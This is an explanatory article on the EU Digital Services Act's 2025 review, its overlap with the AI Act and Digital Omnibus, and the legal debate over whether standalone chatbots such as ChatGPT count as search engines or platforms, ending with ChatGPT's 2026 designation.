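# The European Board for Digital Services and the 2025 review of the Digital Services Act: does the law cover generative AI chatbots?

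## What does the Digital Services Act cover, and what was the 2025 review asked to examine?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on companies that carry, store or publish other people's content online. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in October 2022 as Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, and it has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It covers internet access providers, web hosts, social networks, marketplaces and search engines. A provider's duties depend on what its service does and how many people use it. The heaviest duties fall on services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "very large".

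The legislators settled these categories before generative AI chatbots were widely used. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks after the regulation entered into force. Lawyers have since disagreed over whether any of the categories covers a standalone chatbot, meaning one that is not offered as a feature of a platform or search engine. The DSA required the Commission to carry out a first review by November 2025. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May reported in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

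### From intermediary services to online platforms

The DSA applies only to "intermediary services". Article 3(g), in the text that EU Monitor published as *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), recognises three kinds:

- **Mere conduit:** transmitting information that a user provides over a network, or giving access to the network. Virtual private networks and internet exchange points are examples.
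- **Caching:** transmitting a user's information with automatic, temporary storage along the way, solely to make onward transmission more efficient. Content delivery networks do this.
- **Hosting:** storing information that a user provides, at that user's request, as cloud and file-sharing services do.

Every kind of intermediary service, except providing network access, involves information that comes from a user, whom the law calls a "recipient of the service". A company that publishes only its own material is not an intermediary, so it matters for chatbots that the provider's own model composes the answer.

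The examples come from the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) also states there that a service's classification depends solely on its technical functionalities, that these may change over time, and that authorities should assess each case separately. If only some of a company's services are intermediary services, the DSA applies only to those.

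All intermediaries share a basic set of duties, such as naming a contact point for the authorities and reporting back when a court or authority orders them to act against illegal content. Hosting providers must also let people notify them of illegal content and give reasons when they restrict a user's material. A host is exempt from liability for what its users store unless it learns of illegal content and fails to act quickly.

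The next tier is online platforms, which Article 3(i) defines as hosting services that also disseminate stored information to the public at the request of the user who supplied it. "To the public" means to a potentially unlimited number of third parties. Email and private messaging therefore fall outside the definition, but public groups and open channels can fall within it. A group that requires registration counts as public only if it admits people automatically, without anyone choosing whom to let in.

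The definition makes an exception where public dissemination is only a minor feature, secondary to the provider's main service. For the exception to apply, there must also be objective and technical reasons why users cannot have the feature without the rest of the service, and the provider must not have combined the two to escape the rules. The recitals give the comments section of an online newspaper as a possible example. Comments on a social network do not qualify, because they are not a minor part of what the network offers.

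Platforms must handle complaints from users, give priority to notices from officially recognised "trusted flaggers", label advertisements and explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. They may not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and platforms open to minors must protect them. Marketplaces must also check their traders' identities.

### Where search engines fit

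Search engines have a definition of their own, in Article 3(j), with four elements:

1. The service is an intermediary service.
2. Users can enter a query on any subject, as a keyword, a voice request, a phrase "or other input".
3. The query serves to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language. A search box for one shop's catalogue would not meet this condition.
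4. The service returns results, "in any format", in which the user can find information related to the request. Nothing here requires a list of links.

The second and fourth elements are broad enough to include a typed conversation and a written answer. The first is harder to meet because Article 3(g) covers only conduits, caches and hosts. The recitals give examples of each, but search engines are not among them. They mention search engines only in a longer list of services that can benefit from the liability exemptions "to the extent that" they qualify as one of the three. The legislators plainly meant the law to cover search engines, since they wrote duties for them, but they left open which of the three categories a search engine belongs to.

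Whether a service is classified as an online platform or a search engine also affects its duties. The rules on deceptive design, advertising labels and the protection of minors in Articles 25 to 28 apply to "providers of online platforms" and do not mention search engines. A service that the Commission designates only as a search engine therefore takes on the special duties of very large services, but not those platform duties.

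### How the Commission designates a very large service

Designation as a very large online platform (VLOP) or very large online search engine (VLOSE) starts with user numbers. Since 17 February 2023, every provider of a platform or search engine has had to publish, at least once every six months, its average number of monthly active recipients in the EU over the previous six months. The Commission or the national regulator can ask for a more up-to-date figure and an explanation of how the provider calculated it.

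The definition of an active recipient differs between platforms and search engines. Under Article 3(p), an active recipient of a platform has either asked it to host something or been exposed to information that it hosts and disseminates. Viewing a post is enough, even without an account. Under Article 3(q), an active recipient of a search engine has both submitted a query and been exposed to information "indexed and presented" on its interface. Providers should count each person once where possible, even someone who uses both the website and the app. They may leave out bots if they can do so without tracking people.

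The threshold is 45 million, equivalent to 10% of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the detailed analysis behind the 2025 review, reports growth of 2.7 million people since 2020, far less than 5%.

When a service appears to have passed the threshold for designation, the Commission either consults the member state where the provider is established or takes account of information from that state's regulator. It may rely on the provider's published user numbers, on figures it has requested, or on "any other information available". If it relies on anything beyond the published numbers, the provider has 10 working days to comment on its preliminary findings. A company cannot avoid designation by publishing nothing or not responding. By November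 2025 the Commission had used all three kinds of data, including estimates from third-party data firms.

The added duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its decision. If the service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, the Commission must end the designation, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in May 2025.

Designation can happen quickly. The Chinese-founded retailer Shein opened its marketplace to other sellers in the EU in June 2023, reported 108 million monthly recipients in February 2024 and was designated by April 2024. By the time of the review, the Commission had designated 23 platforms and two search engines (Google Search and Bing).

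Users are harder to count when a service combines intermediary and other functions. The fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own stock alongside products from outside sellers, challenged its designation in court. On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court held that Zalando is a platform to the extent that outside sellers market products there. Zalando could not separate the customers who had seen those sellers' information from the rest, so the Court allowed the Commission to count all 83.3 million. A provider that cannot separate its users in this way therefore risks having all of them counted towards the threshold.

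### What very large services must do

The central duty is the risk assessment under Article 34. Providers must examine the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their service. They do this by the date the duties start to apply, at least once a year after that, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article groups the risks under four headings:

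- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as redesigning a feature, retesting an algorithm or introducing age verification. Every year they must pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance. They must give data access to regulators and, under Article 40, to vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements, offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, and pay the Commission a yearly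 supervisory fee.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach, and up to 1% for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

### Who supervises whom

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent national authority that supervises the DSA in that country. The state where a provider has its main establishment has exclusive power over it, unless the service is very large. Only the Commission can enforce the special duties that Articles 33 to 43 place on very large services. It shares enforcement of their other duties with the home state, whose regulator loses its power over an alleged infringement once the Commission opens proceedings on it. A provider with no establishment in the EU answers to the state where its legal representative is based, or to the Commission if the service is very large.

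The coordinators meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which Article 61 describes as an independent advisory group. Each member state has one vote, and the Board decides by simple majority. The Commission convenes and chairs the meetings and sets the agenda, but has no vote. The Board needs the Commission's consent to adopt its rules of procedure. Under Article 63, the Board supports joint investigations, helps authorities analyse audit reports, issues opinions and recommendations to the coordinators, advises the Commission on proceedings against very large services, and helps develop standards and guidelines. A coordinator may depart from the Board's advice but must explain why.

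Under Article 61, the Board also aims to help supervise very large online platforms, but the article does not mention search engines. The European Commission lists both on its page *European Board for Digital Services*. The omission probably matters little, because Article 63 lets the Board adopt opinions on either kind of service.

Julian Jaursch, who worked on platform oversight at a Berlin think tank, argues in *More than an advisory group* that this job description understates the Board's role, citing powers elsewhere in the DSA. The Commission can impose emergency measures on very large services in a crisis only if the Board recommends it. The Commission must also take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when an offending provider submits a plan to fix its violation. The Board also publishes a yearly report, in cooperation with the Commission, on the most prominent systemic risks.

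The Board's powers do not include designation. The Commission must consult the Board before adopting binding rules on how to count users, but under Article 33 it only has to notify the Board of a designation after making it. The coordinators therefore had no formal vote on whether ChatGPT is a search engine. Their clearest opportunity to address generative AI comes from Articles 61 and 63, which give the Board a part in identifying and analysing "emerging issues".

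### What Article 91 asked for

Article 91 sets the schedule for reviewing the DSA. It required the Commission to evaluate and report by 17 November 2025 on how Article 33 is applied, including which providers the special duties cover, and on how the DSA interacts with other EU laws.

Two reports are due by 18 February 2027, one on the DSA's effect on small and medium-sized firms and the other on the functioning of the Board and the supervisory fee. A full evaluation must follow by 17 November 2027 and every five years after that. It must revisit both questions from 2025 and also examine, among other things, how effective enforcement is and how the law affects freedom of expression. The Commission can propose amendments to the law alongside the 2025 report or the full evaluation. The Board and the member states must supply information for the full evaluation when the Commission asks for it,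 but Article 91 doesn't require them to do so for the 2025 report.

The review was set for an early date partly because no earlier EU law had scaled the duties of online intermediaries to their reach in this way. According to the staff working document, the legislators wanted to know after about three years whether the threshold caught the services behind the best-known systemic risks. They had also pressed for guidance on how a law that applies to every sector fits with sector-specific rules. A Commission presentation to national officials in September 2025, which the Council of the EU circulated as *Article 91 DSA Report* (2025), mentions only this second reason.

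The Commission's accounts differ on what the legislators thought might need changing. The staff working document refers to the distinction between very large platforms and very large search engines, while the review itself, the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), refers to the threshold. The wording of Article 91 is broader than either, because the "scope of providers" also includes which kinds of service belong in the system.

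Article 91 does not mention artificial intelligence. The DSA comes closest to the subject in Article 35, which suggests that very large services mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that could pass for real. That provision addresses synthetic media that a service displays, but not services whose main function is to generate content.

The review could still cover generative AI under either heading. Under "scope of providers", the Commission could ask whether AI services can be platforms or search engines. The second heading covered other laws, "in particular" those listed in Article 2, so it was not limited to them. The September presentation included the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, among the acts under assessment.

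## What did the review conclude about generative AI and about other EU laws?

The Commission published its 2025 report and the staff working document on 17 November 2025, the DSA's deadline. It proposed no change to the law. It concluded that the user threshold and the service categories work, that some AI services may already fall within those categories, and that most other EU laws are compatible with the DSA. But the staff found that the AI Act's main safeguard against duplicate risk assessments is hard to apply.

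### The designation threshold

By November 2025 the Commission had made 25 designations, more than it forecast when it proposed the DSA, and ended one. It designated 19 services in April 2023, three pornographic platforms in December 2023, and another pornographic platform and the marketplaces Temu and Shein in April 2024. Four designations (Amazon, Zalando, Stripchat and Pornhub) went to court, and only Zalando's case had been decided by the time of the report.

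From this record the European Commission concluded that the threshold of 45 million users is "well calibrated" to services that may cause systemic harm. It pointed to Shein and to Temu, which was designated a year after opening its EU marketplace. These cases show that the procedure can work for fast-growing services. It is harder to know whether 45 million is the right number, because the report contains no evidence on the harm that somewhat smaller services do.

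### Two wordings on generative AI

The two documents differ on AI. In the report, the European Commission wrote that business models based on AI systems "may also be considered to provide intermediary services", including as platforms or search engines. If the Commission finds that an AI system meets either definition, the heaviest duties will apply once the system reaches the threshold. The Commission concluded that the existing definitions can keep up with new technology, but said it might have to revisit this conclusion in the 2027 evaluation, partly because of advances in generative AI.

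The European Commission cited generative AI as a reason why the categories might fall short, but in their working document its staff called the categories "future proof" and able to capture "the latest features, such as generative AI solutions". The staff also left room for a revision in 2027, but gave no reason to expect one.

Neither wording commits the Commission to designating a particular chatbot. The report carries more weight than the staff working document because the Commission itself adopted it and sent it to the Parliament and the Council, whereas a staff working document gives the view of the Commission's departments. But the report's conditional sentence about AI systems restates Article 33, and the Commission otherwise promised only to take the findings into account in 2027.

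Article 33 obliges the Commission to designate any platform or search engine that reaches the threshold. If the staff are right that the existing categories already capture generative AI, the Commission cannot delay a designation on the ground that legislators must amend the law first.

Even so, the word "features" leaves it unclear whether standalone chatbots are included, since it could mean an AI assistant inside a social network. In their analysis of the AI Act, the staff wrote more directly that AI systems might count as platforms or search engines "by themselves".

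In *European Commission could envisage a far-reaching simplification of digital legislative framework*, an article for the news service Agence Europe, Stieffatre took the report to mean that the Commission could also review the definition of "intermediary services". That is a fair inference, though the Commission wrote only that it might revisit its conclusion. Nine months later, without waiting for 2027, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the existing definitions.

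### How the DSA fits with other EU laws

For the second half of the review, the European Commission's staff identified 59 EU laws that interact with the DSA. They set aside five that were still under negotiation or in preparation. Of the remaining 54, they found that 46 fully complement the DSA and that eight have at least one provision that may overlap with it.

The staff distinguished three kinds of relationship between laws, and "dark patterns" illustrate all three. These are manipulative or deceptive designs, which Article 25 of the DSA bans on online platforms. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older consumer law, bans misleading and aggressive conduct by traders towards consumers.

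- Interplay without overlap means that the laws supplement each other. The directive protects only consumers, so if a platform's design tricks a small business that sells there, the DSA fills the gap.
- Overlap in the obligation means that both laws regulate the same subject for the same kind of company. A marketplace's false claim that an item is about to sell out is both an unfair commercial practice and a manipulative design. The staff's solution is to treat the directive as the more specific law. Article 25 then covers only designs that neither the directive nor the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, addresses.
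- Overlap in enforcement means that different authorities have power over the same conduct. National consumer authorities enforce the directive, while the Digital Services Coordinator of the platform's home state, or the Commission, enforces the DSA. Each may have to work out whose law applies before it can act.

The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" companies, also restrict manipulative design, so a large platform may have to check a single design against five laws.

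The ratio of 46 to eight probably makes overlaps look rarer than they are for a platform. The staff counted laws rather than obligations, so the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects firms that sell through online intermediaries, counts once even though it overlaps with the DSA on how platforms explain rankings, handle complaints and justify suspending an account. Many of the complementary laws concern matters such as batteries, toys and construction products.

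Companies were less positive. Of the 21 providers that answered the Commission's survey, 71% reported overlapping provisions and 62% reported conflicting or contradictory ones. Commission staff said that in most overlaps two rules apply at once without contradicting each other, but accepted that this can make the law harder to interpret and enforce.

The European Commission wrote in the report that overlapping obligations take up 15–30% of providers' legal and IT resources. Its staff, however, recorded that implementing new legislation in general took up 15–20% of IT resources and 5–15% of legal capacity. Providers expected the share to rise to 20–30%. These are the companies' own estimates, and they do not show how much was due to overlap.

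The staff attributed some of the complexity to member states. Since 2022 the Commission had checked about 160 draft national laws against the DSA and sent objections or comments on 32 of them. It objected most often to drafts that duplicated the DSA's rules on risk assessment.

### Where the AI Act meets the DSA

The AI Act is a product safety law that regulates AI systems, such as chatbots and recruitment tools, and the general-purpose models that many of them run on. The DSA regulates services. A company that offers an AI system to the public may be subject to both laws.

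Recitals 118 to 120 of the AI Act address its connection to the Digital Services Act. Recital 118 is meant to spare companies a duplicate risk assessment. Recital 119 recognises that companies may provide AI systems as intermediary services, such as search engines, or as parts of them. Recital 120 links the AI Act's rules on disclosing artificial content to the risk duties of very large services. The European Commission's staff acknowledged that the recitals can be interpreted in different ways.

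The AI Act and the DSA both apply to manipulation. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's vulnerabilities, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Article 25 of the DSA has no such harm requirement, so it also covers milder conduct. But the AI Act's ban is wider in other respects, because it applies before a product reaches the market and to companies of any size, whether or not they provide an intermediary service.

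The AI Act's ban would therefore apply to a standalone chatbot even if the DSA did not cover it. The ban also matters for a service that the Commission has designated only as a search engine. Article 25 of the DSA does not bind such a service, but regulators can still enforce the AI Act's ban against it.

The two laws' transparency rules fit together more easily. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must also add machine-readable marks to their output, and those who use such systems must disclose deepfakes. The staff considered these duties fully complementary to the DSA's rules on recommender systems and its suggested labels for synthetic media, since a mark that the provider embeds in an image can help a social network detect and label it.

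The staff also found little duplication for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. For example, a very large job site might use one to recommend vacancies. The system's provider must have it assessed before putting it on the market, and the site must follow the instructions and arrange human oversight. Under the DSA, the site must also examine whether its recommendations discriminate. A company subject to both laws may combine the two risk procedures but must still meet both sets of duties.

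### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The most difficult overlap concerns the term "systemic risk", which both laws use. In the AI Act, it means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, while in the DSA it means a risk that arises from the design, functioning or use of a service with very wide reach.

| | AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess the risk | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Provider of a very large platform or search engine |
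| Main source of the risk | What the model can do | How many people the service reaches, and how it works |
| When assessment begins | During development | After designation, then yearly and before critical new functions |
| What the assessment covers | The model, wherever the provider supplies it | The designated service and its related systems |

The two laws partly overlap, because the AI Act's definition also mentions a model's reach and both laws include harm to public health, public security and fundamental rights. But unlike the DSA, the AI Act requires the provider to test the model against attempts to misuse it, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

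Recital 118 is meant to keep a company from doing the same assessment twice. If a very large service contains the model and has gone through the DSA's risk procedure, authorities should presume that the provider has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act. The presumption does not apply if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

The European Commission's staff concluded that this was not "sufficiently operational", for two main reasons. The AI Act applies earlier, when a developer may not yet know that its model will end up in a very large service, and the two assessments may look for different risks. The exception adds a further difficulty, because someone has to examine the model to know whether it poses risks outside the DSA, and that is much of the work the presumption was supposed to save.

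The staff mentioned the case of a provider that builds a model into a very large service and also sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. For example, a company might train a model with systemic risk, use it to write answers in its designated search engine, and sell API access to a small firm that makes a tutoring app.

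1. While the company is developing the model, only the AI Act's risk duties apply to it. There is no DSA assessment yet on which to base a presumption.
2. Before adding the model to the search engine, the company must assess the change under the DSA if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. It might examine whether the answers mislead voters or harm minors. Recital 118 can help here, because the assessment covers the model as part of the search engine.
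3. When the company sells API access, the DSA assessment of the search engine does not extend to the tutoring app or to anything else that customers build. Only the AI Act's framework covers the risks of that supply.

The company therefore needs a full assessment under the AI Act regardless of what it does under the DSA, so the presumption saves it little work. OpenAI is in much the same position because it sells access to its models as well as offering ChatGPT.

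### Who supervises AI inside very large services

At the time of the report, supervision was also divided. National market surveillance authorities enforced most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems. Within the Commission, the AI Office supervised general-purpose models and the DSA teams supervised very large services. A single AI feature on one platform could therefore concern all three.

The Commission proposed a remedy two days after publishing the report, in a set of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in summer 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Office's new powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation.

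Only the AI Office can now enforce the AI Act over AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine. With some exceptions, it also supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider, or a company in its group, developed. ChatGPT appears to qualify on both grounds, so the AI Office would probably still supervise it under the AI Act if a court annulled its DSA designation.

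When a very large platform uses another company's AI system, the AI Office supervises the system's provider, but national authorities still supervise how the platform meets its own duties as a user of the system. A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's remit can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

Under recital 32 of the omnibus, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit are also the "first point of entry" for AI in a very large service. The Commission's DSA teams may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

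These changes remove much of the overlap in enforcement but less of the overlap in obligations. Recital 32 does not explain when a DSA assessment is thorough enough to satisfy the AI Act. It also limits cooperation inside the Commission, because officials may use information they obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

The AI Office can impose fines, as well as periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that the Commission had opened a consultation on 12 October 2026 about draft rules on companies' access to evidence and time limits for fines. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit, up to a maximum of ten years. The Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

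The omnibus also changed when some duties begin. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### The wider simplification of EU digital law

The Commission also planned to use its report in a Digital Fitness Check, an evaluation of how all EU digital laws work together and their combined burden. *The Commission published a report assessing the Digital Services Act’s interaction*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, noted that the check would not include legislative proposals. The check could identify duplicate duties in the DSA, but removing them would require a separate bill.

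Industry finds the simplification programme as a whole too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only bought time. That criticism applies better to the postponed deadlines than to the transfer of supervision, which changes who can investigate and fine a company.

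Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, defended the programme at a privacy conference in November 2026. Duball quotes him in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* as saying that simplification "does not mean deregulation" or weaker protections.

One of McGrath's projects directly concerns dark patterns. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* page presents a proposal for a consumer law of that name, together with a Simplification Directive. At the time of the 2025 report, Stieffatre expected "addictive design" to be a central part of the act. Until the Parliament and the Council adopt a new law, platforms and regulators must still work out which existing rules apply to each manipulative design.

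## Does a standalone chatbot count as a platform or a search engine?

Lawyers who doubt that the DSA covers standalone chatbots usually point out that a chatbot writes its own answers. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that users of large generative models request information but provide hardly any, because the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse describe and reject this argument in *Between search and platform* (2026).

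Hacker's group relied on a 2011 eBay case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose its protection as a neutral host if it promotes its sellers' offers. A company whose model writes the content intervenes more than one that only promotes it. In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, told Jahangir (2025) that ChatGPT does not seem to be a conduit, a cache or a host.

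Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the answers are not hosted content, but argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users put in. It keeps prompts so that people can return to a conversation, and it keeps the instructions and files from which users build their own versions of the chatbot. They also classify Google Search as a hosting service, because it stores queries to personalise results.

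The weak point in treating a chatbot as a host is that hosting means storing information "at the request of" a user. People type a question to get an answer, not to have the question stored. If an implied request is enough, almost any website that stores what visitors type would count as a host.

But the objection cannot settle the question on its own, because the DSA covers Google Search despite similar doubt about which category it belongs to. *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) calls ordinary search engines a special case under the DSA, and says chatbots are even more of one because they also create content. Google's results consist mostly of other people's material, so how closely a chatbot resembles a search engine depends on where its answer comes from.

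### Answers from training, answers from the web, and content from users

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to explain inflation, and it answers from training alone. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit patterns in a huge body of text. The model can then answer without retrieving the original pages, and usually nobody can trace a statement to a particular page.

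Lorente and Gardhouse see answering from training alone as a form of search. They cite research in which models recalled many facts through simple operations on their internal representations, and they compare this to looking something up in an index. The user's need for information is also the same as with a search engine. But Article 3(j) requires searches of websites, and here the model searches none. Recital 119 of the AI Act, which they also cite, describes a chatbot that searches the web first and then writes its answer. Training alone is therefore a weak basis for calling a chatbot a search engine.

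The argument that ChatGPT is a search engine is much stronger when it looks something up, such as this month's inflation figure. It then draws on outside search providers and writes a summary with links. The user can ask about any subject, and the law accepts results "in any format". Some publishers keep their sites out of ChatGPT's results, but the phrase "in principle, all websites" leaves room for such gaps, since Google also indexes only a fraction of the web.

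Barata objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He wanted to distinguish tools that assist a search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even when those answers draw on a search. Article 3(j) does not clearly make that distinction, since it requires only that users can find related information in the results. The distinction would also cast doubt on whether the AI summaries that Google and Bing now add to their results count as search.

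Neither kind of answer makes ChatGPT an online platform, because each answer goes only to the person who asked. But paying users can also create custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with the user's own instructions and files, and list them publicly for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that most custom GPTs meet the platform definition. They conclude that conversations shared by link do not, because ChatGPT has no public gallery or feed where strangers could find them.

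OpenAI could reply that custom GPTs fall under the exception for minor features. Even if that argument failed, the heaviest duties for platforms would apply only if at least 45 million people in the EU used custom GPTs each month, and the number of users is unknown.

### Grok and X

The Commission can avoid most of these questions when a chatbot is part of a service it has already designated. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available inside the social network X, a designated platform. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The investigation followed concern about illegal content from Grok and about children's safety.

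X's risk assessments must cover the network and its related systems. X also hosts and spreads Grok's images and text like any other post when people post them there. The Commission can therefore examine how X handled the risks without deciding whether Grok is an intermediary service.

Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo describe the resulting gap in *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Commission may be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok, so a chatbot could escape the rules simply because its provider offers it separately.

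### Should function decide?

Supporters of designation want regulators to look at what a service does for its users rather than how it works internally. In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi argue that a chatbot shortens an ordinary search by scanning and summarising the relevant websites. They add that the Commission took a "functional approach" to the word "provider" when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. The legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila argued in 2023 that Article 3(j) could cover some generative AI.

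Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi also point to the damage to publishers. They cite research by the company TollBit, which found that click-through rates are 95.7% lower from chatbots than from traditional search. This damage is a reason to want the law to apply, but it does not show that chatbots meet the definition. They also treat systemic risk as a condition of designation, but a provider assesses those risks only after it has been designated.

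After the designation, Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, set out the main counterargument in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. He accepted that a search result can be a summary. But he argued that the law treats intermediaries as essentially neutral towards the content they handle, while most of a chatbot's output appears to be its own. He also noted that generative AI was not yet significant when legislators wrote the definition in 2022.

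The point about the date is the weaker of the two, because the words "in any format" suggest that the legislators did not want to tie the definition to the results pages of the time. The point about neutrality is harder to answer. A summary that stays close to its sources resembles a search result, but personal advice developed over a long conversation with ChatGPT does not, even if ChatGPT ran one search along the way.

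Bassini and Palumbo propose applying the DSA, or a separate regime modelled on it, to generative AI despite the poor fit. Under what they call a "stick-and-carrot" approach, providers would have to assess systemic risks and respond to notices of illegal content. In return, they would receive a host's exemption from liability for what their systems generate.

They want such a regime because the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to models, while some harms also depend on the application. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, its developer can test the model and filter its output. But showing warnings, interrupting the conversation and contacting emergency services are application-level safeguards.

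The exemption could make it harder for someone defamed by a chatbot to hold the company responsible, even though the company's own product generated the text. A separate regime would also need new legislation, whereas the functional reading needs only a Commission decision that the courts uphold.

### What the Zalando judgment adds

No EU court has ruled on whether a chatbot is a search engine. The closest guidance comes from Zalando's challenge to its designation (Case T-348/23). The General Court let the Commission count all of Zalando's users because the company could not separate them.

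Zalando had argued for a figure of about 30 million, based on outside sellers' share of sales. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains why the judges rejected this figure. Where Zalando and an outside seller offered the same item, customers saw a single product page and learned who was selling it only after choosing details such as the size, so sales figures could not show who had seen the outside sellers' information.

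Three parts of the judgment bear on chatbots:

- **Mixed services.** The Court treated Zalando as a platform for outside sellers' goods but not for its own. By the same logic, ChatGPT could be a search engine when it searches the web and fall outside the DSA when it does not. Counting all of a service's users does not bring all of its functions under the law.
- **Edited content.** Zalando checks and sometimes rewrites sellers' descriptions, but the Court held that the information still comes at least partly from the sellers. This helps the argument that a service can rework material and remain an intermediary. The comparison is imperfect, because sellers ask Zalando to store their listings, while most website owners have not asked ChatGPT to summarise their pages. The Court also held that Zalando's own listings are not hosted content, which makes it harder to treat answers from training alone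 as hosting.
- **Counting.** ChatGPT often decides for itself whether to search, and Lorente and Gardhouse would count all its users. The Commission did not need to go that far, because OpenAI's figure for search alone was well above the threshold. The judgment could matter more for a smaller chatbot whose provider cannot tell who has used its search function. Even then, a court would have to extend it from platforms to search engines, which have a different definition of an active user.

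The judgment is not final. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 in Case C-724/25 P, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Brandstätter (2025), in *Zalando to argue EU court used 'flawed definition' in DSA ruling*, reported that the company would contest how the Court defined users, interpreted third-party content and assigned the burden of proof. The Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2026) shows that the case was on the agenda of a committee of member-state representatives in March 2026.

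Google has also gone to court over how the Commission counts users. Its case concerns the Commission's refusal to recategorise Google Shopping, according to MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026).

### How the Commission came to designate ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to the end of September, more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission said it was assessing the figures.

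On 2 February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March. In *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*, an unnamed Commission source told Stieffatre that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

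The Commission missed its target. On 10 April a spokesman said that it was still analysing ChatGPT and had to assess large language models "case-by-case" (Reuters, 2026, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*). On 27 April OpenAI reported a new user figure of about 159 million (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August, using the figure of 159.1 million.

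The search-engine label itself was not new. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission and OpenAI's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024.

### Does the designation cover the whole chatbot?

The European Commission's press release *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (IP/26/1772) does not settle whether a standalone chatbot is a platform or a search engine. It names "ChatGPT" as the designated service, not its search feature. But it classifies ChatGPT as a search engine because the service is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". The release neither excludes ordinary conversation nor classifies it as search. The decision may be clearer, but the Commission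 had not published it when Mast commented two days after the release.

Stan (2026) reports in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that Politico's reporters concluded that most conversations remain outside the designation. On this reading, the DSA covers a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a discussion about whom to vote for.

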